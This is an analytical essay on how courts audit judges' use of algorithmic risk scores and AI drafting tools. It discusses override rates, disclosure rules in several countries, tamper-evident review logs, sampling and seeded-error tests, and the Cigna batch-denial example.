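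Weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little weight to aggravating factors that predict more. They also became more likely to detain low-risk people after a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the stronger judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker ones gave more to demographic factors such as race.

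Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no significant difference. Judges' skill was fairly stable, since their performance in the first half of the period helped predict their performance in the second.

A court should be careful about basing a policy on this finding. The study could not support a rule that only proven judges may override, because its estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify reliably who belonged to the 10%. The judges also had unusually little information. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and almost never included the prosecutor. Judges who hear full argument might have better reasons to disagree.

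The weaker judges may also have been pursuing other goals. Angelova and colleagues tested several by counting only missed court dates, then only new arrests, then only violent ones, and by weighting offences by their cost to society. The results were similar each time. Racial fairness did not explain the weaker judges' performance either, because judges who were more accurate than the tool also tended to produce smaller racial gaps.

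### A trial where the tool was the weaker party

The first randomised field trial of a risk tool with judges took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. Imai and colleagues gave judges the PSA pretrial score in some cases and withheld it in others. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges who had the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Across 1,891 cases, the researchers found that providing it had no significant effect on how often judges were harsh to people who would not have reoffended or lenient to people who did. The result was the same for men and women and across racial groups.

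The evidence suggests that discretion did less harm in Dane County than in the mid-Atlantic city, even though the override rate was much higher (30% compared with 18%). In a later analysis, Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the PSA's recommendations with the decisions of judges working without it. The PSA made more mistakes, mainly by recommending cash bail for people who did not need it, so a Dane County judge who rejected its harsher recommendations would often have been right.

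The two courts used different tools and faced different choices. The Dane County analysis treated judges as choosing between a signature bond, which requires no money up front, and a small or large cash bond. The mid-Atlantic study grouped all decisions into release or detention. The findings don't contradict each other, but together they rule out any general claim that judges' overrides are good or bad. Whether overrides improve decisions depends on how well the particular tool and judges predict, and the override rate doesn't measure either.

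Pooling many studies has not settled the question. Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 observational studies of risk tools and found lower rates of both incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and reoffending (odds ratio 0.85). Effects of that size would reduce an incarceration rate of 40% to about 30%, and a reoffending rate of 30% to about 27%. Those would be worthwhile gains, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and they rated the overall evidence as weak. The randomised trial deserves more weight than these pooled results, even though it covers a single county.

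### Whose cases judges override

An override rate can stay the same even if judges override the scores of different people. A 2019 study described in The Intercept (2020) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate risk score and set cash bail if the defendant was Black. Megan Stevenson, who has studied the state's reform, told the magazine that judges read "moderate" as close to low risk for white defendants and as a warning for Black ones.

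Overrides also reduced the reform's benefits. By the start of 2016, more than half of the initial improvement had disappeared, and the research director of the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy said judges often disregarded the tool. No one oversaw how judges used the scores.

Overrides can widen a racial gap even when no individual judge is prejudiced. Stevenson and Doleac, summarising the early research on pretrial tools, attribute much of the increase in disparities to regional differences in how far courts adopted the tools. If judges in a mostly white county followed nearly all recommendations for release, while judges in a city with many Black defendants rejected half, white defendants across the state would gain more from the tool, even if each judge treated Black and white defendants identically.

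In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide change in racial disparities, but disparities grew in the courts where the tool had the most influence, partly because Black defendants had higher scores. Judges there were also more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores.

About a third of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city, however, produced smaller racial gaps than the tool would have among people with the same potential for misconduct. Lawson and colleagues reviewed 21 articles on risk tools and found little evidence that the tools affected racial groups differently, though they said there were few good studies.

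If a court's records include the direction of each override, it can check without advanced statistics whether judges override suggestions differently for different groups of defendants. Among defendants with the same score, it would count how often judges change a suggestion of release to detention, and detention to release, for each group. A gap between groups would help the court choose which files to read, but it would not prove discrimination, because the cases may differ in ways that the score does not account for.

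### Telling the two courts apart

Both courts have a 2.9% override rate, so finding out which one is letting through 80 wrong orders requires other information. It would help to know why reviewers overrode suggestions, what happened afterwards, how reviewers did on planted tests, and what they thought before seeing the suggestion.

#### Reasons

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, shows how much ordinary data leave out. The study used more than 22,000 misdemeanour cases to search for simple rules that would reproduce each of 21 magistrates' decisions. Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of decisions fitted none of the good rules. A court that compared its judges with a risk tool would find similar puzzling cases, although the study wasn't about overrides.

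The researchers then read hearing records and police forms for a sample of the puzzling decisions. Every one had an explanation: an error in the data or on a form, a charge from outside the county, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but the dataset did not contain. In the dataset, a judge who corrects a clerical error looks the same as one who acts on a whim. With a one-line reason for each decision, the researchers could have told the two apart without going back to the hearing records.

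Reasons would also reveal differences between judges. In similar cases, individual Harris County magistrates reached the same result 76% of the time, but they agreed with each other only about 55% of the time. Two of them disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. If both used the same tool, at least one would have a high override rate for young defendants, and the court would need their reasons to decide whether the problem lay with the tool or the magistrate.

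If an auditor could read the reviewers' reasons for overriding drafts in the two drafting courts, the auditor could see that 20 of the 29 overrides in the first court corrected a real error, compared with 27 of 29 in the second. This would be a useful hint, but the auditor would still miss the 80 wrong drafts that the first court's reviewers accepted, because reviewers record reasons only when they override.

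#### Outcomes and planted errors

For bail, the court can check whether people who were released came back for trial, but not whether those who were detained would have. Judges who override towards detention therefore can't see their mistakes, while those who override towards release sometimes learn of theirs from the news. Randomly assigning cases, which made the mid-Atlantic study possible, is an easy way to make the outcomes more informative.

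Draft rulings have no such outcome to measure. Successful appeals and later corrections come closest, but few people appeal small claims. Having a second person independently read accepted drafts would provide better evidence. In a random sample of 100 accepted drafts from each court, that person would expect to find about eight wrong drafts in the first court and most likely none in the second.

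Courts can measure *d* directly by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, in test files and counting how many the reviewers catch. If each court planted 50, reviewers in the first would catch about 10 and reviewers in the second about 45.

#### The reviewer's own view first

In the fourth method, the reviewer reads the file and enters a provisional answer before seeing the suggestion, then gives a final answer. The system stores both answers and the suggestion. Suppose two judges each decide 100 bail cases this way.

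| Cases out of 100 | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| First view matched the suggestion | 88 | 60 |
| First view differed, and the judge switched to the suggestion | 2 | 30 |
| First view differed, and the judge kept it | 10 | 10 |

Both judges have an override rate of 10%, but judge A accepted the algorithm's suggestion in two of the 12 cases where she had initially disagreed with it, while judge B did so in 30 of 40. A court that stored only final decisions could not detect this difference.

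Judge B's record would not prove automation bias. If the software predicts better than he does, he is right to switch, and the mid-Atlantic results suggest that many judges would do well to switch more often. The court would still need to know the outcomes to decide whether his 30 changes were improvements. With the first view on record, the court can list the cases in which the software may have changed the decision, which are the ones most worth checking.

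Laboratory experiments give some idea of how much algorithmic advice changes people's predictions. In a study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend and changed their predictions in 7% of cases after receiving an algorithm's advice. That 7% is a share of all cases, including those where the advice matched the participant's own prediction. If participants had already agreed with the algorithm in 70% of cases, for example, they would have changed their predictions in nearly a quarter of the cases where they disagreed.

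The 7% also doesn't show whether stating a view first makes people more accurate or only more stubborn, since someone who has committed to an answer may defend it against good advice. In another experiment, by Green and Chen, people who received an algorithm's recommendations predicted better than people who did not, but significantly worse than the algorithm alone. They were evidently rejecting good advice as well as bad. In the Los Angeles experiment on default judgments, by contrast, students working with the assistant did about as well as the assistant alone.

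None of these participants was a judge deciding a real case, so a court that adopted the method would partly be testing it. It could do so fairly easily for bail. The mid-Atlantic city printed the recommendation in the same report as the defendant's record, so a judge could hardly form a view before seeing it. A court could instead withhold the recommendation and the scores until the judge had clicked "release" or "detain".

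Writing a full provisional judgment before reading the software's draft ruling would defeat the purpose of the software, but a short note would be enough. In the unpaid-debt claim, the judge could enter "claim succeeds, contract rate, 1,200 interest" before opening the draft. If the draft applied the statutory rate and she signed it with 800 in interest, the record would show that she had changed her mind, and a reviewer could ask why.

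Even a short note takes time, because the judge has to read the file before the draft. As with written reasons, a court could ask for the note in only a random tenth of cases. Judges may take more care in those cases than in the others, so the results would probably make them look more careful than they usually are. Some may also enter a hasty guess just to see the suggestion, though the worst cases would be visible from the times in the system log.

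## Who may see the record

Who may read a record affects what a court can get people to write in it. A judge may be willing to type "claim succeeds, contract rate" before opening the software's draft if only an auditor will read the note, but she will be less willing if the losing party can quote it on appeal.

At least six readers have some claim to a review record, and most of them could also misuse it.

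| Reader | What the reader could claim to need | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | Her own entries, to answer a complaint or learn which errors she misses | She could tidy them up afterwards if the system lets her edit them |
| The court's administration | The cases that a faulty version affected, and the time that checking takes | It could rank judges by speed or by agreement with the software |
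| An auditor | Everything, including prompts and rejected drafts, in a sample of cases | A leak would expose the judge's thinking |
| The parties | Whether software was used in their case, for what, who checked it and against which sources | The loser could search the record for grounds of appeal |
| An appeal court | The same, and the original draft if a ground of appeal depends on it | It could start reviewing how the judge thought instead of what she decided |
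| The public | Which tools the court uses, how often, and with what results | Campaigners could single out individual judges |

### The argument for secrecy

A judge who wants the record closed could argue as follows:

1. Judicial deliberation is confidential.
2. Prompts and rejected drafts reveal deliberation.
3. Prompts and rejected drafts must therefore stay closed.

Courts widely accept that a judge's deliberations should be confidential, and Chubut's highest court relied on this principle in the Esquel case. A judge who expects her tentative thoughts to become public will be slower to try out an argument that she may have to abandon. The same confidentiality usually covers her staff. Schwartz (2026), a California judge, writes in *Beyond chatbots* that courts have generally not disclosed how judges work with their clerks and research attorneys. When the Los Angeles court began testing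 a drafting tool, its chief spokesman compared the tool to this kind of help. Briefly's *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* reports his comment that research attorneys and law clerks had long helped judges with summaries, research and drafting. If software does a clerk's work, a judge could reasonably expect the same privacy when she uses it.

The second premise is often true. Suppose the judge in the unpaid-debt claim asks for a draft in the lender's favour, has doubts, asks for one in the borrower's favour, and finally rules for the lender. The borrower would want to attach the second draft to her appeal, as a fluent ruling in her favour from the court's own computer, although it would show only that the judge had considered her side properly. Other prompts, such as "Summarise the witness statements", reveal nothing like this, because any judge might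 give them in any case.

The argument justifies keeping prompts and drafts from the parties, but not from everyone. Clerks and fellow panel members already see a judge's deliberations, and a court could hold an auditor to the same duty of confidentiality. The argument also doesn't cover the rest of the record.

### What a court can open

The court can give the parties the validator's name, the version of the system and any standing instructions it wrote without revealing what the judge thought. An instruction to prefer the statutory interest rate, for example, applies to every debt claim, so it is closer to a court policy than to deliberation in one case. Borrowers and lenders have good reason to want to see it.

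Sources are slightly harder to separate from the judge's reasoning. If the system retrieved three judgments on forged signatures, the parties could guess that the judge had wondered about forgery. The risk is small if the list is released with the ruling, since the judge will have explained there whether she thought the signature was forged. The parties should not normally see the judge's prompts, her provisional view or any drafts she rejected.

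The main reason to let parties see any of the record is that a party can't challenge the use of a tool she doesn't know about. A court could reply that she is entitled to challenge only its stated reasons, which is enough if her only complaint is bad reasoning but not if the tool also brought in facts. Schwartz points out that judges must decide on the evidence in the case record, and she wants courts to stop their tools from adding information from training data. If a judge reads in a chatbot's output that a lender routinely backdates its contracts, the lender is entitled to respond before the ruling. Secrecy of deliberation protects the judge's assessment of evidence and does not extend to evidence that one side never saw.

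When a party has a specific ground for suspicion, a judge with no part in the case could read the closed material privately and tell the parties, for example, whether it contained an outside fact, without showing them the prompts. This would be slow and shouldn't be routine. Schwartz has about 930 civil cases and one-third of a research attorney. If parties asked for this in a tenth of those cases and each request took an hour, her court would spend about 93 hours on them. A standard statement with every ruling, which the software could fill in, would take far less time.

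### Brazil: the court knows and the party may not

Brazilian courts must register AI use internally, but few judges mention it in their rulings. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça gives outsiders better access to information about the tools themselves. Article 12 of its resolution provides for access by the bar, public lawyers, prosecutors and public defenders to audit and monitoring reports and the system's settings. Under Article 5, if there are signs that a system has violated fundamental rights, the bar and prosecutors can also see its impact assessments and petition the national committee to consider an audit.

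The bar could thus learn that a court had changed its drafting tool's interest rule in March, but a debtor's lawyer would still not know whether the tool had drafted her client's order. Article 33 requires courts to tell users clearly about AI in the services they receive. But courts can meet that duty with general notices, and the article lets the judge who signs a ruling decide whether to mention AI in it.

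A reason for this caution appears in Article 1, under which litigants should be aware of AI use, where applicable, without harm to the efficiency or "credibility" of judicial decisions. Disclosure is most likely to damage a ruling's credibility when the software produced most of it, which is also when the litigant has most reason to know. The court's system must already register the use, so it could print the same fact on the ruling with almost no extra work.

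### California's rule and the Learned Hand trials

California's rule 10.430, which took effect in September 2025, requires courts that allow generative AI to adopt policies on its use. Those policies have to require disclosure only if the final version of a work provided to the public "consists entirely of generative AI outputs" (Judicial Council of California, 2025). A label or statement must describe how the court used AI and identify the system.

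The word "entirely" makes the duty easy to avoid, because a clerk who rewrites one sentence of a ten-page document has arguably taken it outside the rule. The rule also omits most of what matters to a losing party. Hill (2025), in *Rule and Standard for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court-Related Work*, explains that it covers court staff for any purpose but judges only for tasks outside their adjudicative role. A separate standard, 10.80, deals with judges. Schwartz cites it when she suggests that judges consider disclosure, particularly if their use of AI goes beyond what litigants might reasonably expect. That test weakens as AI spreads, because judges would no longer owe an explanation to litigants who expect them to use it for drafting.

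CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) reports that the superior courts of Los Angeles and Riverside counties are testing Learned Hand, a tool that drafts orders and research memos using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Los Angeles has a contract worth about $314,000. Riverside is paying $10,000 and has given seven attorneys access. It says it doesn't use the tool for tentative rulings, the proposed rulings that California courts issue before a hearing.

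Both courts' policies require disclosure only if AI wrote the whole document. According to Briefly, judges in Los Angeles must review and edit the tool's draft before adopting a tentative ruling. The edit is a sensible safeguard, but it also means the adopted ruling is never entirely AI output, so a judge who follows the court's instructions never has to disclose the use of AI.

It is unclear whether the tool has been used on live cases. The Los Angeles court's executive officer told CalMatters that six judges and their research attorneys were mainly using it for research, summaries of motions and help with tentative rulings. A court spokesperson said the tests used motions that judges had already decided. Both statements could be true if the judges were practising on old motions, but the contract allows tests on live ones, and neither court would say whether plaintiffs knew about the tests.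 CalMatters also found that the Los Angeles contract permits use on motions to suppress evidence in criminal cases, although the court says it has no immediate plan to use the tool outside civil cases.

Tentative rulings would be a good place for disclosure. The parties can argue against them at the hearing, so a line stating that software had prepared the draft would let them check its citations and facts while the judge could still change her mind. Correcting an error then would cost everyone much less than an appeal.

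### The position statement in England and Wales

The October 2026 position statement of the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary covers the adoption, oversight and review of judicial AI tools. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, quotes the statement's requirement that the responsible judge review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. Judges may use only approved tools, with web access disabled and data kept in the UK. The judiciary has also run pilots, partly to find out how much human checking the outputs need.

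A steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI will assess new tools and uses before they go ahead and provide a route for raising concerns, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. Judges and staff can use that route because they know which tools they have used. A litigant often won't know of anything to report, since judges generally needn't describe their preparatory work. Neither Rose nor Scottish Legal News mentions a duty to tell parties when a judge has used AI in their case.

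Transparency in England and Wales has so far mostly meant publishing the rules. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which also applies to clerks and judicial assistants, gives transparency and open justice as reasons for putting the guidance online. The Ministry of Justice's *Courts* (2025) records that when a member of the House of Lords asked about safeguards and transparency, the minister pointed to this guidance and to the judiciary's own procedures. The guidance sets out what judges should do with AI but does not record what the judge in a particular case did, so Judge McNall's account of his document summaries gave the parties information they could not have found there.

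The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, recommends that people declare the use of AI in preparing witness statements and expert reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). There is a fair reason to treat witnesses differently from judges, because a statement is worth little if the words and memories aren't the witness's own, while anyone can test a judge's published reasons. That reason is less convincing when a judge relies on a machine's summary of the statement.

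### Quebec's guidelines

Quebec's courts also decided against compulsory disclosure, but they allow judges to do much less with AI. Lee describes joint guidelines that the Court of Appeal, the Superior Court, the Court of Quebec and the municipal courts adopted after the reports of false citations in a fraud judgment. Judges may use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, to do administrative work, and to find information in a specified set of sources. They may not use it for legal reasoning, assessing evidence, deciding the outcome or drafting reasons.

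Not telling the parties is easier to defend under those limits, because a party loses little by not knowing that software corrected the grammar in a judgment. But she has to trust that the judge used the software for nothing else, and only a record of the text before and after the software changed it could prove it.

This proof is important under Canadian appeal law. In *Cojocaru*, which Lee discusses, a trial judge copied large parts of the plaintiffs' submissions into his reasons almost word for word. The Supreme Court of Canada held that copying does not automatically invalidate a judgment. Courts presume that a judge did the job properly, unless a reasonable person would conclude that the judge never independently decided the issues. Lee thinks a judgment written with AI would probably fail this test. That seems too strong, since a judge can decide a case and then have software write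 up the decision. Quebec's guidelines would forbid this, however.

The defendants in *Cojocaru* could at least make the argument, because they could compare the plaintiffs' submissions with the judgment. If a judge copies from a chatbot, the parties have no original to compare. To rebut the presumption, they would need a document that only the judge has, and that the judge may have deleted.

### Logs as a way of watching judges

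Judges also have reason to fear their own courts seeing the record. A system log can record how long each judge spent on a draft and how often she rejected one. If promotion depends on speed, a judge who rejects 30% of drafts while her colleagues reject 5% may start accepting more of them, whether or not her rejections were right. Chinese court leaders already use software to identify rulings that deviate from earlier ones.

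Ramos (2026), in *Resolução n. 615/2025 do Conselho Nacional de Justiça sobre Inteligência Artificial*, gives a reason for concern in Brazil, where the same council writes the rules on judicial AI and disciplines judges. In February 2025 the council censured a judge who had failed to stop a prosecutor's misogynistic remarks during a jury trial. One ground was that he had not followed the council's protocol on judging with a gender perspective, which began as a recommendation in 2022 and became binding in 2023. Ramos, a court adviser, argues that judges and staff now follow the council's instructions almost automatically.

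That censure had nothing to do with AI, and most people would probably agree with it, but it shows how guidance can become a ground for discipline within a few years. A Brazilian judge who is told today that AI logs are for "statistics, monitoring and possible audit" might reasonably wonder whether they will be used for discipline by 2029.

#### Bans in France and India

France's justice reform law of March 2019 contains the best-known protection against profiling. It forbids anyone to reuse the identity data of judges and registry staff to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. Offenders risk up to five years in prison. The Constitutional Council upheld the ban, reasoning that profiles could lead to pressure on judges or help parties choose a favourable court.

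The ban belongs to the rules on publishing court decisions, so it is aimed at outsiders such as legal technology companies. It probably wouldn't stop a court president from studying the court's own logs. The Supreme Court of India's draft regulations address monitoring within courts more directly by prohibiting AI surveillance of judges, but they may not cover a registrar who counts rejected drafts in a spreadsheet without using AI.

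A broad ban would also prevent some research. The study of bail judges' overrides in the mid-Atlantic city required comparing judges with one another, though it didn't require publishing their names. A law can allow comparison under code numbers while forbidding anyone to link the codes to judges.

France's ban on profiling could even make it easier to open records to the parties. A debtor can reasonably ask which clerk checked her order, but a company that collected ten thousand such answers could profile every clerk in the country. With a ban in place, the court can give each party the clerk's name in her own case with less fear that someone will collect the names to profile clerks.

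Inside the court, administrators can do most of their work with figures grouped by version and type of case, without names. Small courts should pool their figures with those of other courts. Otherwise, if a court with two judges reports 40 overrides, a judge who knows that she made 10 also knows that her colleague made 30. Named records should be available only for a specific complaint or an audit, and only to people who have no say in promotions.

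### Deleting prompts or keeping them

Parties may want a judge's prompts deleted because the prompts can contain medical details, addresses or allegations about a child. Brazil's resolution requires both an option to delete prompts and a register of AI use for possible audit, but an auditor can do little with a register entry if the court has deleted the prompt.

The two provisions conflict less than they seem to. Article 20 requires only that deletion be possible, so a court may keep its prompts. It can also keep its own copy while having the supplier delete the other at once, because private facts on a company's servers are a new risk to the parties. The court's copy mostly repeats facts from the case file, which the court has to protect anyway. Prompts are safest in that file, under the same access rules, because a central store of every prompt would be a tempting target for thieves.

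A prompt adds the judge's thinking to the file, so a judge may favour deletion on privacy grounds when her real concern is keeping that thinking secret. Restricting access would address that concern without destroying evidence. If prompts can be disclosed widely, as New York's rules allow, a judge who expects strangers to read hers may switch to a chatbot on her own account, leaving the court with no copy. The temptation is greater where the court has no tool of its own, as Lee reports was the case in Quebec.

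The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) describes research on an AI tool that transcribes social workers' notes without keeping the original audio. This may soon cause problems in family courts in England when a social worker has to give evidence months later. If a parent disputes a sentence in the transcript, nobody can check it against the recording.

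Courts may also need to keep records for longer than a few months. The fault in the English divorce form went undiscovered for more than four years. A court that kept logs for only the EU's six-month minimum would have deleted the evidence for most of the affected cases before anyone found the fault. A court could reasonably delete prompts once the time for appeals and complaints has passed, but keep the version, the validator's name, the sources and a sealed copy of the original output for several more years. If a fault was discovered in that time, staff could still find the people it had harmed.

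## How records are checked

A court that keeps review records for years needs a way to check whether they are true. The invented record below is for the unpaid-debt claim, where the software applied the statutory interest rate of 8% instead of the contract's 12%.

### One complete record

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Suggestion | Draft order for the lender: 10,000 plus 800 interest; unedited text saved on 9 March 2026 at 10:02 |
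| Version | Model release of 12 January; standing instructions no. 17; web search off; document index of 2 March |
| Sources retrieved | Contract, claim, defence; judgments A, B, C and D |
| Sources cited | Contract; judgments A, B, C, D and E |
| Sources opened | Clerk: contract, defence, judgments A to D; searched for E and did not find it. Judge: contract, judgment B |
| Validators | P. Marsh, clerk, for citations and arithmetic; Judge I. Falk for outcome and reasons |
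| Time spent | Marsh 10:10 to 10:31; Falk 14:05 to 14:17 |
| Choices on screen | Accept, edit or reject, with the same box for reasons under each |
| Changes | Marsh removed judgment E; Falk raised the interest from 800 to 1,200 |
| Reason | "Clause 7 sets 12%. Judgment B, paragraph 14: contract rate continues after default." |

Software can fill in most of these fields. Marsh and Falk had to type only the failed search, who checked what, and the reason for the change.

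An auditor can't check the human review from the final order alone. Peralta points out that a legal text can seem reasonable and well written even when nobody can explain what material the tool received or what the professional checked before adopting the result. The auditor therefore has to check whether the court has an entry for every suggestion, whether anyone has altered the entries, whether they agree with the case files, and whether the people named in them really reviewed the drafts.

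### Missing entries

To find missing review entries, an auditor has to start from the system log, where the software labels each draft it produces, and look for the review entry that matches each draft. Reading the review entries alone won't show that one is missing.

Suppose the log lists 1,000 drafts for March and the court holds 962 review entries. Matching them by case number gives 955 pairs, leaving 45 drafts without an entry and seven entries without a draft. Judges may never have opened some of the 45, in which case the court should have marked them "not opened". If any became signed orders, the court has no evidence that anyone reviewed the drafts, and someone should read those orders promptly. The seven unmatched entries could contain typing errors, or they could record reviews of text from a private chatbot that the court's log doesn't cover.

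Personal accounts are the biggest gap in this method. CNJ's *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) reports a survey of 51 Brazilian courts in which 12 listed personal accounts, free or paid, as their licensing arrangement for AI.

The state court of Amazonas, in northern Brazil, approved a resolution in July 2026 that requires judges and staff to declare in its case system when they use AI in a decision or in work that influences one, according to *Uso de IA na justiça do Amazonas precisará ser declarado* (Júnior, 2026). Anyone who fails to do so risks a warning or disciplinary proceedings. The court exempts uses it considers merely instrumental, such as correcting text, translating, summarising material to organise it, and drafting routine procedural orders. An auditor can compare the declarations with the logs of the court's own tools, but has nothing to compare them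 with when someone uses a private chatbot.

Another check is to search signed orders for leftover chatbot text. O Tempo's *Despacho em SC usa IA com comandos antes de decisão judicial* (2026) describes an order from Santa Catarina, in southern Brazil, that the court published with the instructions to the AI still in it, a mistake much like the one in Esquel. A search for typical phrases takes minutes, but it misses any order from which someone has deleted them.

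### Altered entries

After a complaint, a clerk might be tempted to add a judgment to the list of those she opened. Time stamps and hashes make such changes visible.

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a text. The same text always produces the same code, but changing a single digit produces a completely different one. With a well-designed method, nobody can in practice find a second text that gives the same code. In a chained log, the software calculates each entry's code from the entry and the previous entry's code. The codes in this example are invented, and real ones are much longer.

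| Entry | Previous code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| 10:31, Marsh removes judgment E | 0000 | 4b9e |
| 14:17, Falk changes interest to 1,200 | 4b9e | c207 |
| 14:20, Falk signs the order | c207 | 91fa |

If someone later changes an entry's time from 10:31 to 10:51, the auditor's software will recalculate the code for that entry and get, say, d35c. The next entry still contains the original code, 4b9e, so the codes don't match and the auditor knows where to look.

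An administrator with full control of the log could change the entry and then recalculate every later code. To guard against this, the court can send its latest code each night to an outside body, such as an audit office. If anyone later rewrites the log or deletes its last few entries, the court's chain will no longer match the code the outside body holds. That body learns nothing about the cases, because it can't work backwards from the code to the entries. The court's clock could also be wrong, so an independent time-stamping service can add its own time and digital signature to the code.

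Chaining also makes it easier to delete private material. A court can delete a prompt and leave its code in the chain. If the judge later produces a copy of the prompt, the auditor can recalculate the code and confirm that the copy is genuine. The software should add a long random number to the prompt before calculating the code, and the court should delete its copies of both, so that only the judge has them. Otherwise someone could guess a short prompt and check the guess against the code.

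Brazil's courts already use a simpler check for their documents. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça's minutes, *Ata N. 2429823* (2025), end with two codes that readers can enter on the council's website to confirm that the document is authentic. The council's data-integrity rules cover the data behind AI models but not entries about human review.

A hash or time stamp does not guarantee that an entry is true. If Marsh had falsely entered at 10:31 that she had read four judgments, the chain would have preserved the entry unchanged.

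### Comparing entries with the file

The auditor tests what Marsh and Falk recorded by repeating their work. He opens the contract and finds the 12% rate in clause 7, which confirms that a year's interest on 10,000 is 1,200. He searches for judgment E and, like Marsh, finds nothing. He compares the saved draft with the signed order and finds only the two changes listed in the record. The legal database's log shows that Marsh opened judgments A to D that morning. If the court calendar had shown Falk in a hearing at 14:05, the auditor would have needed to ask who was using her account.

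Then he reads the judgments. A, B and C support the order, but D applies the contract rate only to loans between businesses, and this borrower is a consumer. The outcome is still right because the other judgments are enough. Marsh's entry is also truthful, since she did open D. But she missed that it didn't apply, and comparing logs would not have revealed this.

#### How many records to read

If checking each record takes half an hour, one auditor can't check the records for 20,000 orders a year. Checking a random sample of 300 would take 150 hours, or about four weeks.

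Suppose the auditor finds no failures in a sample of 300 records. If the true share of failed records is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300, which is about 4.9% when *p* is 1%. A court with a failure rate of 1% or more would therefore produce a clean sample less than one time in twenty, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of records in a clean sample gives approximately the same limit. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

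A limit of 1% still allows for nearly 200 failures among 20,000 orders. It holds only if the auditor chooses the records at random, rather than accepting 300 files from the head clerk, and recognises every failure he sees. If he would notice only half of the failures, a clean sample supports a limit of about 2%.

The auditor may also want to read the fifty fastest approvals, where problems are more likely, but should report those results separately because these approvals are not typical of the court's work.

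Williams doubts that statistics can establish the reliability of generated documents. He contrasts document generation with electronic disclosure, where lawyers use software to find relevant documents in a large but fixed collection. People can label a sample of that collection and measure how much the software missed, and courts have accepted such evidence for more than a decade. Williams argues that each generated document is a particular piece of writing, and that a judgment about one does not generalise to others.

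An auditor can use a sample to estimate how many of the orders a court issued with AI last year fell short of a stated standard of review, even though every draft was different. Those orders are a fixed collection, and the auditor can check whether the review of each sampled order met the standard. The differences between drafts are a good reason not to predict how a tool will handle a new kind of case from its results on old ones, but they are a weaker objection to auditing records.

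### Seeded errors

A court can test reviewers directly by planting errors for them to catch. It should plant these errors in closed cases or mock files, because a missed error in a live case could harm a party. The software should also block anyone from issuing an order in a test file. Airports test security staff in a similar way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

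Suppose reviewers catch 41 of 50 planted errors, or 82%. Another 50 errors might have given a somewhat different result, and a standard calculation gives a 95% range of roughly 69% to 90%. If the reviewers caught 45 of 50 the following year, the court couldn't be confident that they had improved, because the range for that result, about 79% to 96%, overlaps the first. With 200 planted errors and the same 82% catch rate, the range would narrow to about 76% to 87%.

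The overall rate may not show large differences between kinds of error. In this invented breakdown, the reviewers are very good at finding fake cases but poor at noticing missing ones.

| Planted error | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Citation of a case that does not exist | 15 | 15 |
| Wrong sum or date | 15 | 14 |
| Real case that does not support the draft | 10 | 7 |
| Leading case missing from the draft | 10 | 5 |
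| Total | 50 | 41 |

If the court had planted only fake citations, it would have reported a perfect score. But ten errors are too few to measure precisely how often reviewers catch one kind of mistake. If they catch five of ten missing cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 24% to 76%.

A study by Liu and colleagues, which Williams reviews, used the same kind of test on software, measuring how well AI systems verified citations in legal briefs with injected errors. The systems reliably spotted non-existent cases and mismatched names, but not wrong page references or misrepresented content. The system that found the most errors caught 83% of them, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. A court's test should therefore include clean drafts as well as faulty ones, to identify reviewers who catch errors only because they reject nearly everything.

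The court can use the catch rate to estimate how many errors remain after review. If 5% of real drafts contain an error of the kinds it planted, reviewers who catch 82% will leave errors in about 0.9% of all drafts, or between 0.5% and 1.6% given the range for the catch rate. To replace the assumed 5% with a measured rate, the court needs someone to check a random sample of original drafts independently.

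Reviewers will be more careful if they can tell which files are tests. The court should warn reviewers that tests take place, without identifying the files, and make the test files look like ordinary work. Some reviewers will still recognise an old case, so the catch rate in daily work is probably a little lower than the measured rate.

Checking the records can benefit honest reviewers. The São Paulo judge who told Galf that his team always checks everything could support that claim with a figure.

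### Review times and the Cigna denials

The 12 minutes logged for Falk are a plausible time for reading a short draft, a contract clause and one judgment. Twelve seconds would have been too short to read them.

The best-known example comes from American health insurance. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna, a large insurer, rejected certain claims. Software flagged claims in which the patient's diagnosis was not on Cigna's list of acceptable diagnoses for the test or treatment. Company doctors then signed off on the denials in batches, without opening patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

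Every denial had a doctor's approval, so an audit that only counted signatures would have found nothing wrong. The times showed the approvals could not have been individual medical reviews. Cigna disputed the reporting. It said the process used simple sorting technology to speed up payments and did not deny anyone care, because the reviews took place after treatment.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge found some of the claims legally plausible and allowed that part of the case to continue, without deciding whether the patients had proved them. Since January 2025, California law has required a doctor or other qualified health professional to decide what is medically necessary when insurers use AI.

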